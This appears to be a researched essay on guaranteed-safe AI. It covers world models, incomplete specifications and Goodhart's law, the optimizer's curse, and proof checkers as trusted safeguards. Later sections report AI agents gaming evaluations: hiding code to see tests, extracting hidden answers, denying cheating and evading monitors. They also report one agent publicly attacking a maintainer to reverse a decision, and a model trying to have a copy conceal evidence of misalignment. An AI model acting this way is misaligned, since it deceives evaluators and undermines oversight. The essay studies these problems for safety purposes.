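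A gatekeeper checks one proposed plan at a time, so it never has to cover all possible plans at once. But it must predict all the effects that matter to the specification, for whatever plan comes next, while the planner needs to predict only whether its chosen plan will reach its goal. The planner's prediction problem is therefore usually easier, and an AI system's success at it is weak evidence that anyone can certify plans.

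Even if a dangerous AI system does contain a model accurate enough for the verifier, people would still have to extract and audit it. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* notes that the world models researchers read out of a generative model's predictions are often incoherent, and that experts dispute whether a network represents such a model internally at all. A model that exists only as billions of weights would be at Level 1 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues. According to them, if it covered human behaviour accurately, it would be an artificial general intelligence, so the developer would need assurance about a second system as capable as the first. The reply shows that accurate prediction may be possible in the areas where AI is most dangerous, but not that people could obtain a model they can read in time to use it as a safeguard.

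### Whether every method needs assumptions

In their last reply in the 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the objection would count against any safety method, since every method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also suggest that if nobody can build a model good enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way.

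The first part is correct, and explicit assumptions are valuable. Russell and colleagues describe a verification theorem as stating that *if* the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. When φ is written down, a regulator can dispute it and an engineer can test it. A developer who relies on months of trials also assumes that the world will resemble the trials, but may never write this down.

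But methods differ greatly in how much they assume. People who trust the cap on the charging line assume that one switch works. Trusting a text message without the cap means assuming something about the habits of a thousand households and the apps they use, which is much harder to check. The argument that everyone must assume something is no reason to choose the method that assumes more. It also supports explicit models only as far as people can read them. If φ is a neural network that predicts how society will react, its assumptions are about as hidden as those of the AI system it is supposed to check.

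### World models that machines learn and verify

Since nobody can write a model of the open world by hand, guaranteed safety there depends largely on whether machines can learn models that also support guarantees. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, warns against treating better prediction as progress towards assurance. A learned model may predict more collisions when visibility is poor, but an engineer also needs to know what will happen if visibility worsens during a journey or a sensor degrades. The oven's engineer could find this out by experiment, whereas correlations in past data may not reveal it. According to Zou, learned models typically leave out the operating limits, uncertainty bounds and causal links that a safety argument needs.

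Engineers often replace a large simulation, such as one of air flowing over a wing, with a *reduced-order model* that keeps only a few variables. For classical linear models, they could calculate in advance how far wrong a particular prediction might be. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) finds no accepted method for doing the same with neural models of dynamics. The paper discusses a formal guarantee for learned models, but that guarantee concerns the structure of what the model has learned and does not limit the error of any single prediction. The guarantee also assumes Gaussian variables and noise whose character never changes, which is nearly as restrictive as assuming linearity.

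Other work from 2026 obtains stronger results by limiting what the model covers. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* presents OpenWorld, in which the world model is a readable program instead of a set of weights. Where people know the governing law, the program can follow it exactly and a checker can confirm this. But the method gives up what a network might have learned about phenomena whose laws nobody has written down.

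Cameras are another candidate for a learned model. The equations of a drone's motion are well known, but no equation gives the image its camera will record on a cloudy afternoon. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) treats the camera as a generative model that can produce many images for the same position. An earlier method produced only one image per position, which left out the variation that makes such systems hard to verify. The learned part is still small and sits within a state-based model of the vehicle, and any proof still depends on whether the generated images include the images the real camera will record.

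*World Models in Pieces* (2026) uses an agent's demonstrated performance to identify the transitions, or steps from one state to the next, on which the agent's predictions should be reliable. It does not try to certify the whole model. The result is a map of where the agent can safely operate, which the paper calls a scoped audit. The map covers only transitions that people can check in a trusted test environment, so it does not extend to an unknown world without further assumptions.

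*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) makes the broadest proposal, which is for agents to learn a world model and verify it continuously as they act. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report a working system. Delgrange writes that current methods for verification during learning either need an accurate model of the safety-relevant surroundings, need fully known dynamics, or fail to scale to large problems. One technique, safe policy improvement, keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. This is close to what guaranteed-safe AI needs, but so far it works mainly in small settings and needs a lot of data. Recent theorems extend it to deep learning, though Delgrange notes that they do not yet come with practical algorithms that use the world model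 to act.

Delgrange illustrates the agenda with a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data included none of the forklifts that use it. In the proposed design, the verifier would detect how little data supports the prediction and mark the route as uncertified. The robot would then have to keep to the main corridor until it had more data. In a warehouse, this delays the robot by a few minutes, and somebody can inspect the shortcut. An AI system that advises people or trades in markets would constantly face uncertified actions, and collecting the missing data would often mean trying the risky action on real people.

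## Objectives and constraints written by people

Even with an accurate world model, people have to decide which results are acceptable. In control engineering and operations research, people rarely get the objective and constraints right on the first attempt. They write a rough version, watch what the machine does with it, and revise it. The safety record of these fields is therefore partly due to this revision, which works only under certain conditions.

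### Tuning a controller

Consider the water tank again, without disturbances, so that x′ = x + u. One way to design its controller is to choose a weight r and compute the rule that minimizes the sum of

x² + ru²

over all future steps. The first term penalizes deviation from the desired level, and the second penalizes use of the valve. The best rule corrects a fixed fraction k of the deviation at each step, where

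k = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4r)).

An engineer who starts with r = 2 gets k = 0.5. The level returns to its target quickly, but at the edge of the safe range the controller commands 0.5 from a valve that can deliver only 0.3, and the large corrections wear the valve out. After seeing this, the engineer raises r to 20. This lowers k to 0.2, giving the controller that the earlier proof showed keeps the tank safe.

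The engineer adjusts the weight on valve use until the tank behaves well. A weight of twenty doesn't require anyone at the plant to believe that using the valve is twenty times as bad as a deviation in the water level. Most of what the engineer means by behaving well is not in the formula.

### A missing constraint in a hospital rota

Operations researchers revise constraints in much the same way. Suppose a ward needs one nurse on each of four consecutive twelve-hour shifts, from Monday morning to Wednesday morning. Ana costs £240 a shift, Ben £270 and Cal £330. Nobody may work more than two shifts, and each handover between nurses costs £15 in overlapping pay. The manager uses a solver to find the cheapest rota, which gives both of Monday's shifts to Ana and both of Tuesday's to Ben and costs £1,035.

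Under this rota, Ana works for 24 hours without a break. The manager never thought to forbid this, because no human planner would have suggested it. The solver chose it because the objective rewards long stretches of work, which save on handovers. Once the manager adds a rule that nobody works two shifts in a row, the solver alternates Ana and Ben, at a cost of £1,065. If Ben then complains about getting the night shifts every week, the manager can add a limit on nights too.

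The manager could fix the error for three reasons. It was easy to spot, because the rota fits on a page and anybody can see what is wrong with a 24-hour shift. The harm was tolerable, because the manager could correct the rota before Monday. Even a missed error would probably have meant one exhausting day, though a tired nurse can make a fatal mistake. The third reason is that the solver did not resist correction. It treats a new rule as another input and cannot hide the rota or stop the manager from editing it.

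### Specifying harm

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who draft contracts. Both have to translate their goals into something that can guide another party's behaviour, and both leave gaps. When a contract has a gap, the parties can renegotiate or a court can decide what they would reasonably have intended, but a solver fills a gap with whatever scores best on its objective.

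The gaps are much harder to close when the specification concerns harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss how to define harmful advice from a chatbot. Suppose a patient asks whether to stop taking a medicine that causes dizziness. If advice is harmful when it leaves the patient worse off than before, either answer could be harmful, because the patient might fall if they keep taking the medicine or have a stroke if they stop. A better definition would compare the outcome with what would have happened without the advice, but nobody can observe that. A developer could instead ask whether a competent doctor would have given the same advice, but competent doctors disagree.

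All three conditions for repair are also less likely to hold here. A patient who has a stroke months later may never connect it with the conversation, so the developer may never learn of the error. The patient's loss is permanent. A sufficiently capable system might also resist correction, which a rota solver cannot do.

### Goodhart's law in a recommender system

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a less reliable guide once people start to optimize it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this law and illustrates it with a recommender system, a program that chooses which posts or videos to show each user. Such systems apply conventional optimization to people on a large scale.

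In the illustration, the designer cares about advertising revenue A, the quality of engagement B, the diversity of content C and the well-being of the community D. The true value of a state is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and the space on their screens are limited, which the model represents by

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard, so the designer tells the system to maximize only A + B. Such an incomplete objective is called a *proxy*.

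Suppose A and B start at 1, C and D start at 7, the system raises A and B together, and nothing can fall below zero.

| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimization | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimizing the proxy also raises the true value, from 16 to 20. After that, the system takes more from diversity and well-being than it adds to revenue and engagement, and the true value ends below 16. The proxy rises throughout, so a designer who tracks only the proxy sees steady progress. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate the same model and find that the true value eventually falls below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

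The simulation shows how the mechanism works but does not measure any real platform. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do argue that the gap between engagement metrics and what people value contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarization online. Their illustration also leaves out how people respond to the ranking. Unlike the equipment in a refinery, publishers can learn that a ranking rewards clicks and write headlines to attract them, and users' habits may change with what they see. The ranking then alters the data that engineers use to tune it.

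### When an incomplete objective must fail

The theorem covers any number of attributes, provided that the proxy leaves out at least one. It rests on five assumptions:

1. The person benefits from more of any attribute, but more of any attribute uses up a limited resource.
2. Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person. Diminishing returns often have this effect.
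3. The proxy never changes, and it always rises when an attribute it includes rises.
4. The system pushes the proxy as high as it can go, or upwards without end if it has no maximum.
5. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these assumptions, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The argument applies to any chosen level of utility. States that reach that level are acceptable, and the second assumption ensures that one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state, the system can take a little from an omitted attribute and use the freed resource to raise an included one. This makes the proxy higher than in any acceptable state, so a system that keeps maximizing it must end up in an unacceptable state. The same is true of every optimization algorithm that gets close enough to the proxy's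 maximum.

The fifth assumption helps explain why incomplete objectives caused so little trouble in the older fields. A dispatcher's solver may ignore air quality, but the worst it can do is run the dirtiest station at full power. The rota solver ignored fatigue, but it could not give anyone more than two shifts. A general-purpose system may be able to affect many more of the things its designers left out, and much more strongly. However, the theorem does not show how soon the damage begins, and a recommender system that stopped at the best state would have done only good.

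Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is for the system to hold constant every attribute that the proxy omits, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This requires the system to protect many things that nobody has listed. The second is for a person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing in the worst case, because the system could ruin an omitted attribute before the first review for a tiny increase in the proxy. The person's safest choice in that case would be to switch the system off immediately.

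Guaranteeing improvement requires further conditions, close to those in the rota example. The system must not waste what it takes from omitted attributes. It must change the world slowly enough for the person to react and must not hinder the person's revisions. The proxy must also contain the attributes that matter most at the time. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the right choice at first, since a small amount of the limited resource produces seven times as much revenue as diversity. Once all four attributes reach 5, they matter equally, and the person should stop the system or change the proxy.

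The model depends on the assumption that the person can observe all four attributes, which they must do to recognise that moment. But the designer left well-being out of the proxy because it was hard to measure. Regular revision therefore works best for omissions whose effects people can easily notice, such as a 24-hour shift.

### Specifications that a system can fully satisfy

To avoid Goodhart's law, Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. An objective such as "maximize revenue" has no stopping point, so a more capable system will keep pursuing it. Once a system has met the requirement that well-being be at least 4, the specification gives it no reason to do more. Such a specification does not meet the theorem's third assumption, because it stops rewarding improvement at some point.

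This is an advantage, but the system still has to choose among the plans that meet the specification, and its developer will usually want the most useful one. The optimization pressure then comes from a separate objective. Suppose the recommender maximizes revenue and engagement subject to a specification. The final states are as follows.

| Specification | A and B, each | C | D | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
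| None | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Diversity at least 4 | 6.48 | 4 | 0 | 17.0 |
| Diversity and well-being at least 4 | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |

With both limits, the result is close to the best possible value of 20, even though the objective is as crude as before and neither limit is ideal. A rough specification can thus be very good if it covers everything important. If it omits well-being, the optimizer drives well-being to zero while fully satisfying the specification.

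Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. They grade world models and verifiers on separate scales, so a proof at the top of the verifier scale may concern a specification graded near the bottom of its own scale.

### Guarantees for constraints that nobody can check directly

Some researchers have tried to apply constrained optimization to language without first writing a formula for harm. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, use *chance constraints*, which limit the probability of breaking a rule. Their system chooses the most useful action u for which

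Pr(c(u, s) < 0) ≤ r,

where s is the unknown state of the environment, c is negative when the action breaks the rule, and r is a threshold that the user sets.

In the chatbot version, a language model drafts 16 answers, and a second network, the safety classifier, labels each as harmful or harmless. The classifier makes mistakes, so the framework estimates its error rates from labelled examples. It then calculates the probability that an answer is harmful given the classifier's label. If no draft meets the threshold, the chatbot declines to answer.

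For example, suppose that 10 per cent of drafts are harmful, and that the classifier passes 5 per cent of harmful drafts and 90 per cent of harmless ones. The chance that a passed draft is harmful is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.6 per cent,

which meets a threshold of 1 per cent. But the user has to supply the initial figure of 10 per cent. If users begin to ask more dangerous questions and 30 per cent of drafts are harmful, the same calculation gives 2.3 per cent, and the guarantee fails.

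The labelled examples also influence the classifier's training, so the classifier looks more accurate than it is. To compensate, Kim and colleagues allow each of the classifier's outputs to shift by a set margin and use the least favourable result. Their theorem holds if this margin is large enough and the labelled examples are close enough to the inputs the system will receive.

Kim and colleagues test the framework on three tasks. In production planning, the system sets quantities for four products within a materials limit and must stop making any product with low demand. In a simulated navigation task, an agent must reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. With ten million labelled examples, it achieved collision rates below one in 10,000. The language task uses a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They report results up to 28, 140 and 3 times safer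 than previous methods at similar performance. Violations stayed below the chosen thresholds in the production and language tasks.

In the language experiment, the "harmless" labels came from another pretrained network that scored the answers for safety. The guarantee therefore limits how often that network would rate an answer unsafe, and people would still have to show that its ratings track harm. In production planning, by contrast, anyone can count the units of demand.

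More data can reduce the classifier's errors, but the amount needed may be very large. Kim and colleagues prove that the number of labelled examples needed for an error rate α is at most proportional to α⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of input dimensions. Halving the error rate multiplies this bound by 16 for four dimensions and by about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The number actually needed may be far lower than this upper bound, but the bound is too large to be reassuring for inputs as varied as human language.

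*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) places the check in training instead. Its algorithm uses part of the data to choose a candidate model and the rest to test it, and must satisfy

Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here alg(D) is the model trained on data D, g is positive when the model breaks the constraint, and δ is the permitted chance that the algorithm returns such a model. If the data cannot support the guarantee, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". This makes the lack of evidence explicit, much as a gatekeeper rejects plans without a proof, but the developer still has to supply g.

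For AI agents that use software tools, a rule may also depend on several uncertain judgements at once. Suppose a company forbids its agent to send customer data to outsiders, and two detectors each miss such data 1 per cent of the time. Both will miss it once in 10,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 100 if they fail on the same files. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) does not assume independence when it calculates an upper bound on the risk that an agent breaks such a policy. The method ran with little delay on benchmarks in which agents use a computer terminal or call tools. It suits policies that people can write as logical rules, so it supports guarantees about those policies much better than a general guarantee that advanced AI is safe.

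### From intent to formal specifications

This problem is easier in software than in medical advice, because people can run a program and look at its output. The Computing Community Consortium's *Beyond Code Engineering Trustworthy Software Systems with AI at Scale* (2026) still calls on the field to rethink how it captures what users want. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) describes the task as translating informal requests into specifications that a computer can check.

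A user who asks a coding assistant to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every repeated number, which gives 1, 3, 4. If the assistant picks the wrong reading, its program can still run without errors. Lahiri describes a range of specifications that would expose the mistake. The range starts with tests that list a few inputs and expected outputs, followed by conditions that the program checks each time it runs, and then logical statements that a verifier proves for every input. It ends with specialised languages in which the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from it.

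Tests can be effective. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ and has the user choose the correct output. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share who correctly judged AI-generated code rose from 40 to 84 per cent. Another system, 3DGen, turned written standards into specifications for 20 network protocol formats, from which other tools produced verified programs for reading messages. In work on real errors in large Java projects, conditions written by language models were useful but caught only one bug in eight.

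A correct proof is of little use if the specification is wrong, and Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". In one example, GPT-4 wrote a two-line specification for a program that should list the elements two lists have in common. It required that every element of the answer appear in both lists and that the answer contain no repeats. Expert reviewers rated the specification strong, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A verifier would approve that program, and anyone who selected the fastest verified program would probably end up with it.

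An automated check found the error. It tests the specification on a correct answer, such as 2 and 3 for the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, which the specification should accept, and then on an altered version, which it should reject. Across the full evaluation, such checks found three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors. But the method needs known correct answers. A programmer can supply these for a list of numbers in seconds, but when a patient is deciding about a medicine, nobody may know the right answer, even years later.

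### Narrowing the task or getting help with the specification

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have several replies to the difficulty of specifying harm. One, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that a narrow service needs only a narrow specification. A program that reads network messages or solves a rota does not need a definition of harm. This is a good reason to build specialised systems where they are adequate, but it helps less once people combine them. For example, one service might find addresses and another write persuasive letters, each within its own specification, and a fraudster could use the two together to cheat pensioners. Somebody would then have to write a specification for the combination.

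Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest starting from a requirement on the whole system, as with the driverless car. Engineers can likewise define a blackout without defining a perfect demand forecast. The approach works when the unacceptable outcome is a physical event that people can recognise. For a chatbot, the outcomes that matter are in its users' lives, so a requirement on the whole system would still need a definition of harm.

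Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help people draft and criticize specifications. This is plausible, since automated checks in Lahiri's examples found mistakes that experts had missed. An AI assistant could have asked the ward manager whether one nurse may work for 24 hours before any solver proposed such a shift. People would still have to answer such questions, and they would disagree about many that involve harm. They would also depend on the assistant to raise the right questions. If the same model drafts a specification and then criticizes it, it may overlook the same omission both times.

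## Fixed solvers and general-purpose optimizers

How much damage a gap in a specification can do depends on the optimizer. The solver that gave Ana a 24-hour shift could exploit only gaps concerning nurses, shifts and pay, because its model contained nothing else. A general-purpose agent with the same incomplete specification could also exploit a bug in the payroll software or a manager who approves rotas without reading them. Guaranteed-safe AI would use such agents, so it needs guarantees that don't depend on trusting the optimizer.

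### How a solver and an agent search

The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, solves a linear program by moving between corners of the set of permitted plans. In the dispatch problem, it might start with nothing from station A, 300 megawatts from B and 600 from C, at a cost of £55,500. Shifting 100 megawatts from C to B brings B to its limit and lowers the cost to £53,000. Shifting the remaining 500 megawatts from C to A brings A to its limit and lowers the cost to £28,000. No further shift saves money, so the method stops. Programmers wrote the rule for every step, and each step only compares prices and limits.

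People write the training algorithm for an agent such as a language model that can operate a computer, but they don't write the procedure the trained agent uses to plan. That procedure results from training, which adjusts billions of weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

| | Linear programming solver | Trained general agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search procedure | Programmers wrote it | Emerged from training |
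| Options | Values of the listed variables | Anything its tools allow, including options nobody listed |
| Objective | The formula it receives | Whatever training reinforced, which may differ from the instructions |
| Overseers | No variable represents them | It has learned about people, tests and monitoring |
| Changes in method | When someone edits the code | With each round of training |

The online essay *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes* recommends limiting the options before a search begins. For example, a thermostat's designer can leave lighting a fire off the list of options, so the thermostat never has to evaluate it and rule it out as unsafe. The essay also recommends listing known-safe options rather than forbidden ones. A linear program has this kind of list built in, but an agent confined to one would lose much of its generality.

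A solver's objective is the formula in its input. If someone changes station C's price from £70 to £10, the plan changes accordingly. An agent's behaviour is less directly linked to its instructions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system may fail to adopt a goal in the intended way even if people specify it correctly. For example, a system trained to maximize a score based on human feedback could get a high score by taking control of the mechanism that records it.

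The dispatch problem also has no variable for the dispatcher, so the solver's plan, unlike an agent's, cannot depend on who is watching. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. After the library's maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack to pressure him into reversing the decision.

Experience with a solver also stays relevant for longer, because the program remains the same until somebody edits it, whereas retraining can change how an agent works in ways nobody intended.

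Engineers can combine the two kinds of system. *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes* argues that an opaque process for modelling the world is safer if it feeds a well-understood process for choosing actions. A grid operator could forecast demand with a neural network and choose the plan with a linear program. The plan would then be three numbers within known ranges, but the solver would still optimize against a forecast that might be wrong.

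### Why stronger search makes model errors matter more

Fixed solvers exploit model errors too. Suppose the line from station B is rated at 300 megawatts but can carry only 290 on hot afternoons. Human dispatchers left a margin and never sent more than 280 through it. Their records are accurate and show no failures over many years, but they cover only loads up to 280. The solver sends 300 because each megawatt from B instead of C saves £25, and this overloads the line on the first hot afternoon.

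Selection causes errors even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose a planner compares schedules that would each cost £30,000. Each cost estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of £500, and the planner picks the schedule with the lowest estimate.

| Schedules compared | Average error in the chosen estimate | In pounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 280 |
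| 100 | 2.5σ | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | 2,430 |

Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. The chosen schedule looks cheap only because its estimated cost happens to be too low, and a larger search finds larger errors.

Errors of this kind grow slowly, and the search can still be worthwhile. If the true costs also vary with a standard deviation of £500, the best-looking schedule among a million appears about £3,440 cheaper than average. On average, half of that saving is real, so the planner overestimates the saving but still finds a better schedule.

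Rare, serious errors are more dangerous. Suppose a safety check wrongly approves one plan in a million, and the search draws ten million plans independently. The chance that they include at least one wrongly approved plan is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 99.995 per cent.

Whether the search picks such a plan depends on how the error relates to the objective. If wrongly approved plans cost as much as other plans, the cheapest plan is wrongly approved only about one time in a million. If they are cheaper than all the others, the search picks one almost every time. The second case is a concern because many safety limits rule out plans that would otherwise save money. A plan that passes a limit because of an error in the model keeps that saving, as with station B's line.

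An accurate error rate measured on random plans can therefore mislead, because the operator needs to know how often the check fails on the plans that the search selects. To keep the chance of wrongly approving a plan in ten million random draws below 1 per cent, the error rate must be below one in a billion. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion error-free tests, and a search ten times as large would need ten times as many. If the search can target plans where errors are likely, even this many tests may not be enough.

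The chatbot that Kim and colleagues tested, which drafts 16 answers and checks each with a safety classifier, could have the same problem. Suppose the classifier passes 5 per cent of harmful drafts, and a user makes a request so dangerous that all 16 drafts are harmful. If the classifier's errors are independent, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one draft will pass.

Experiments have found similar effects in trained systems. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on reward models, which are networks that learn to predict how highly a better judge would rate an output. Optimizing too hard against such a model can make the outputs worse by the standard of a stronger reference model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications in their own programme may therefore need to be highly accurate when the systems they apply to are good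 at optimizing or planning.

Solvers and agents thus differ partly in degree. In one sense the linear program is already as strong as an optimizer can be, because no intelligence could find a cheaper plan for the same stated problem. But it can exploit only errors in eight numbers (three prices, three capacities, one line rating and one level of demand), and engineers can check each of them. The overload cannot exceed the error in the line rating, so a margin of 20 megawatts, which costs £500 an hour, covers any error up to that size. A general agent might exploit an unwritten assumption, such as that the prices in the database are the real ones, and engineers can't set a margin for that kind of error.

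### Evidence that agents pursue the score

An agent that only did its assigned task would have no reason to exploit flaws in how people score it. Recent tests show that many agents exploit such flaws, though rates vary widely.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts the model's attempts to cheat, which METR defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

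| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

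The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. According to the institute, quoted in CyberScoop, the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Monitors that rely on the models' answers or written reasoning would therefore miss some of the cheating.

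The institute's results came from tasks where the models had to find hidden strings, so cheating may have been unusually easy. *CheatBench* covers ten kinds of work, including mathematics, creative writing and software engineering. In a typical test, the agent has to work out where someone took a photograph, using only visual clues. The image file's metadata points to a second file that contains the coordinates. An agent may notice the pointer without penalty, but Phan and colleagues count opening the second file as cheating.

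The nine agents' overall scores ranged from 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. An agent's behaviour in one kind of work poorly predicted its behaviour in another. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in five categories but 62 per cent in mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra scored zero in software engineering but 100 per cent on tedious calculations. In a protein design test, Claude Opus 5 failed seven times and then wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs, but it opened the file in its next command.

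Explicit instructions such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Cheating rates also depended on the software that connects a model to its tools. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42 per cent of cases with Meta's own software and 97 per cent with a general-purpose alternative. In a chess test, changing one sentence of the prompt sharply reduced cheating, which suggests that some of the measured cheating reflects how agents interpret a task. But misunderstanding can't explain a case like the protein designs, where the agent had itself stated the rule.

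Training also appears to matter. On matched tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than three newer ones and were less likely to cheat after finding one. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had reported only a few cases among models available in 2025. On 40 cybersecurity tasks, it identified GPT-5 finding solutions online three times, OpenAI's o3 once, and none of the other models it examined. CAISI's tests and the planted-clue tests differ too much to show how fast cheating has increased.

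Judging whether an agent has cheated takes some interpretation, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) offers a more mechanical check. It gives agents a data-analysis task with a shortcut planted in the public data but not in a held-out set. An agent that relies on the shortcut scores better on the public data than on the held-out set, so the gap helps reveal whether it used the shortcut. This works because the benchmark's designers know where the shortcut is, whereas nobody has a list of the flaws in a world model.

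Some newer results are much better. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and found cheating in 0.8 per cent of cases for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Capable agents therefore do not inevitably cheat at high rates. But if an agent cheated independently in 0.8 per cent of tasks, the chance of at least one case in a thousand tasks would still be 99.97 per cent. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score on their own benchmark shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planned.

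Low rates could also mean that agents have learned to avoid detection. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of *CheatBench*, told IT Brew (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*) that agents know they are being monitored and that evading the monitors can be the most efficient way to obtain their reward. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

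METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such overt misconduct, since this suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR would worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. *CheatBench* gives some evidence that current agents are not very strategic, since those that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less often. These tests show that people cannot assume, as they can with a solver, that an agent's objective is the one in its instructions. They do not show that agents want to harm anyone. Phan and colleagues add that pursuit of the score contributed to a 2026 incident in which agents under test broke into another company's systems.

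### An untrusted search with a trusted checker

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can accept all of this evidence and reply that their approach does not require trusting the optimizer. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the approach does not depend on how the AI system was produced. As with a solver's dual prices, people have to trust only the checker, the small program that verifies each proof.

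This reply also deals with the selection problem for proofs. Ten million attempts are dangerous if the checker wrongly accepts one in a million. If it never accepts an invalid proof, a larger search yields more valid proofs and still no invalid ones. A deceptive agent can waste the checker's time or withhold a proof, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted.

A proof is also harder to game than a set of tests. Suppose an agent has to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, and its score depends on three test pairs. An agent that has found the tests can write a program that recognises those pairs and returns 0 for everything else. Now suppose the score depends instead on a proof that the result r satisfies

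r ≥ a,  r ≥ b,  and  r = a or r = b,  for all numbers a and b.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview about the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple says that feedback from proof checkers is much harder to "reward hack" because a system must prove correctness in every case, not only in the test cases. A system can't satisfy the checker with a program that works only on the test cases, because no valid proof of correctness exists for that program.

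Mathematics may already offer an example. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It originally ran to 17.4 million lines, more than anyone could realistically read, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If the report is right, a mathematician can rely on the result by reading the definitions and the statement of the theorem and trusting the checker, whatever Claude was trying to do when it wrote the proof.

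### What the checker leaves open

The checker has to be right about every proof an optimizer could submit, which is a stricter standard than a low error rate on typical proofs. Some of the neural network verifiers in the 2025 competition failed this standard by reporting false properties as proven. A small program that only checks the steps of a finished proof is much easier to get right, and users can run two checkers written by different programmers. The agent must also be unable to alter the checker or its report. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the software around its tasks, so this is a serious requirement, but preventing such tampering is a familiar kind of problem in computer security.

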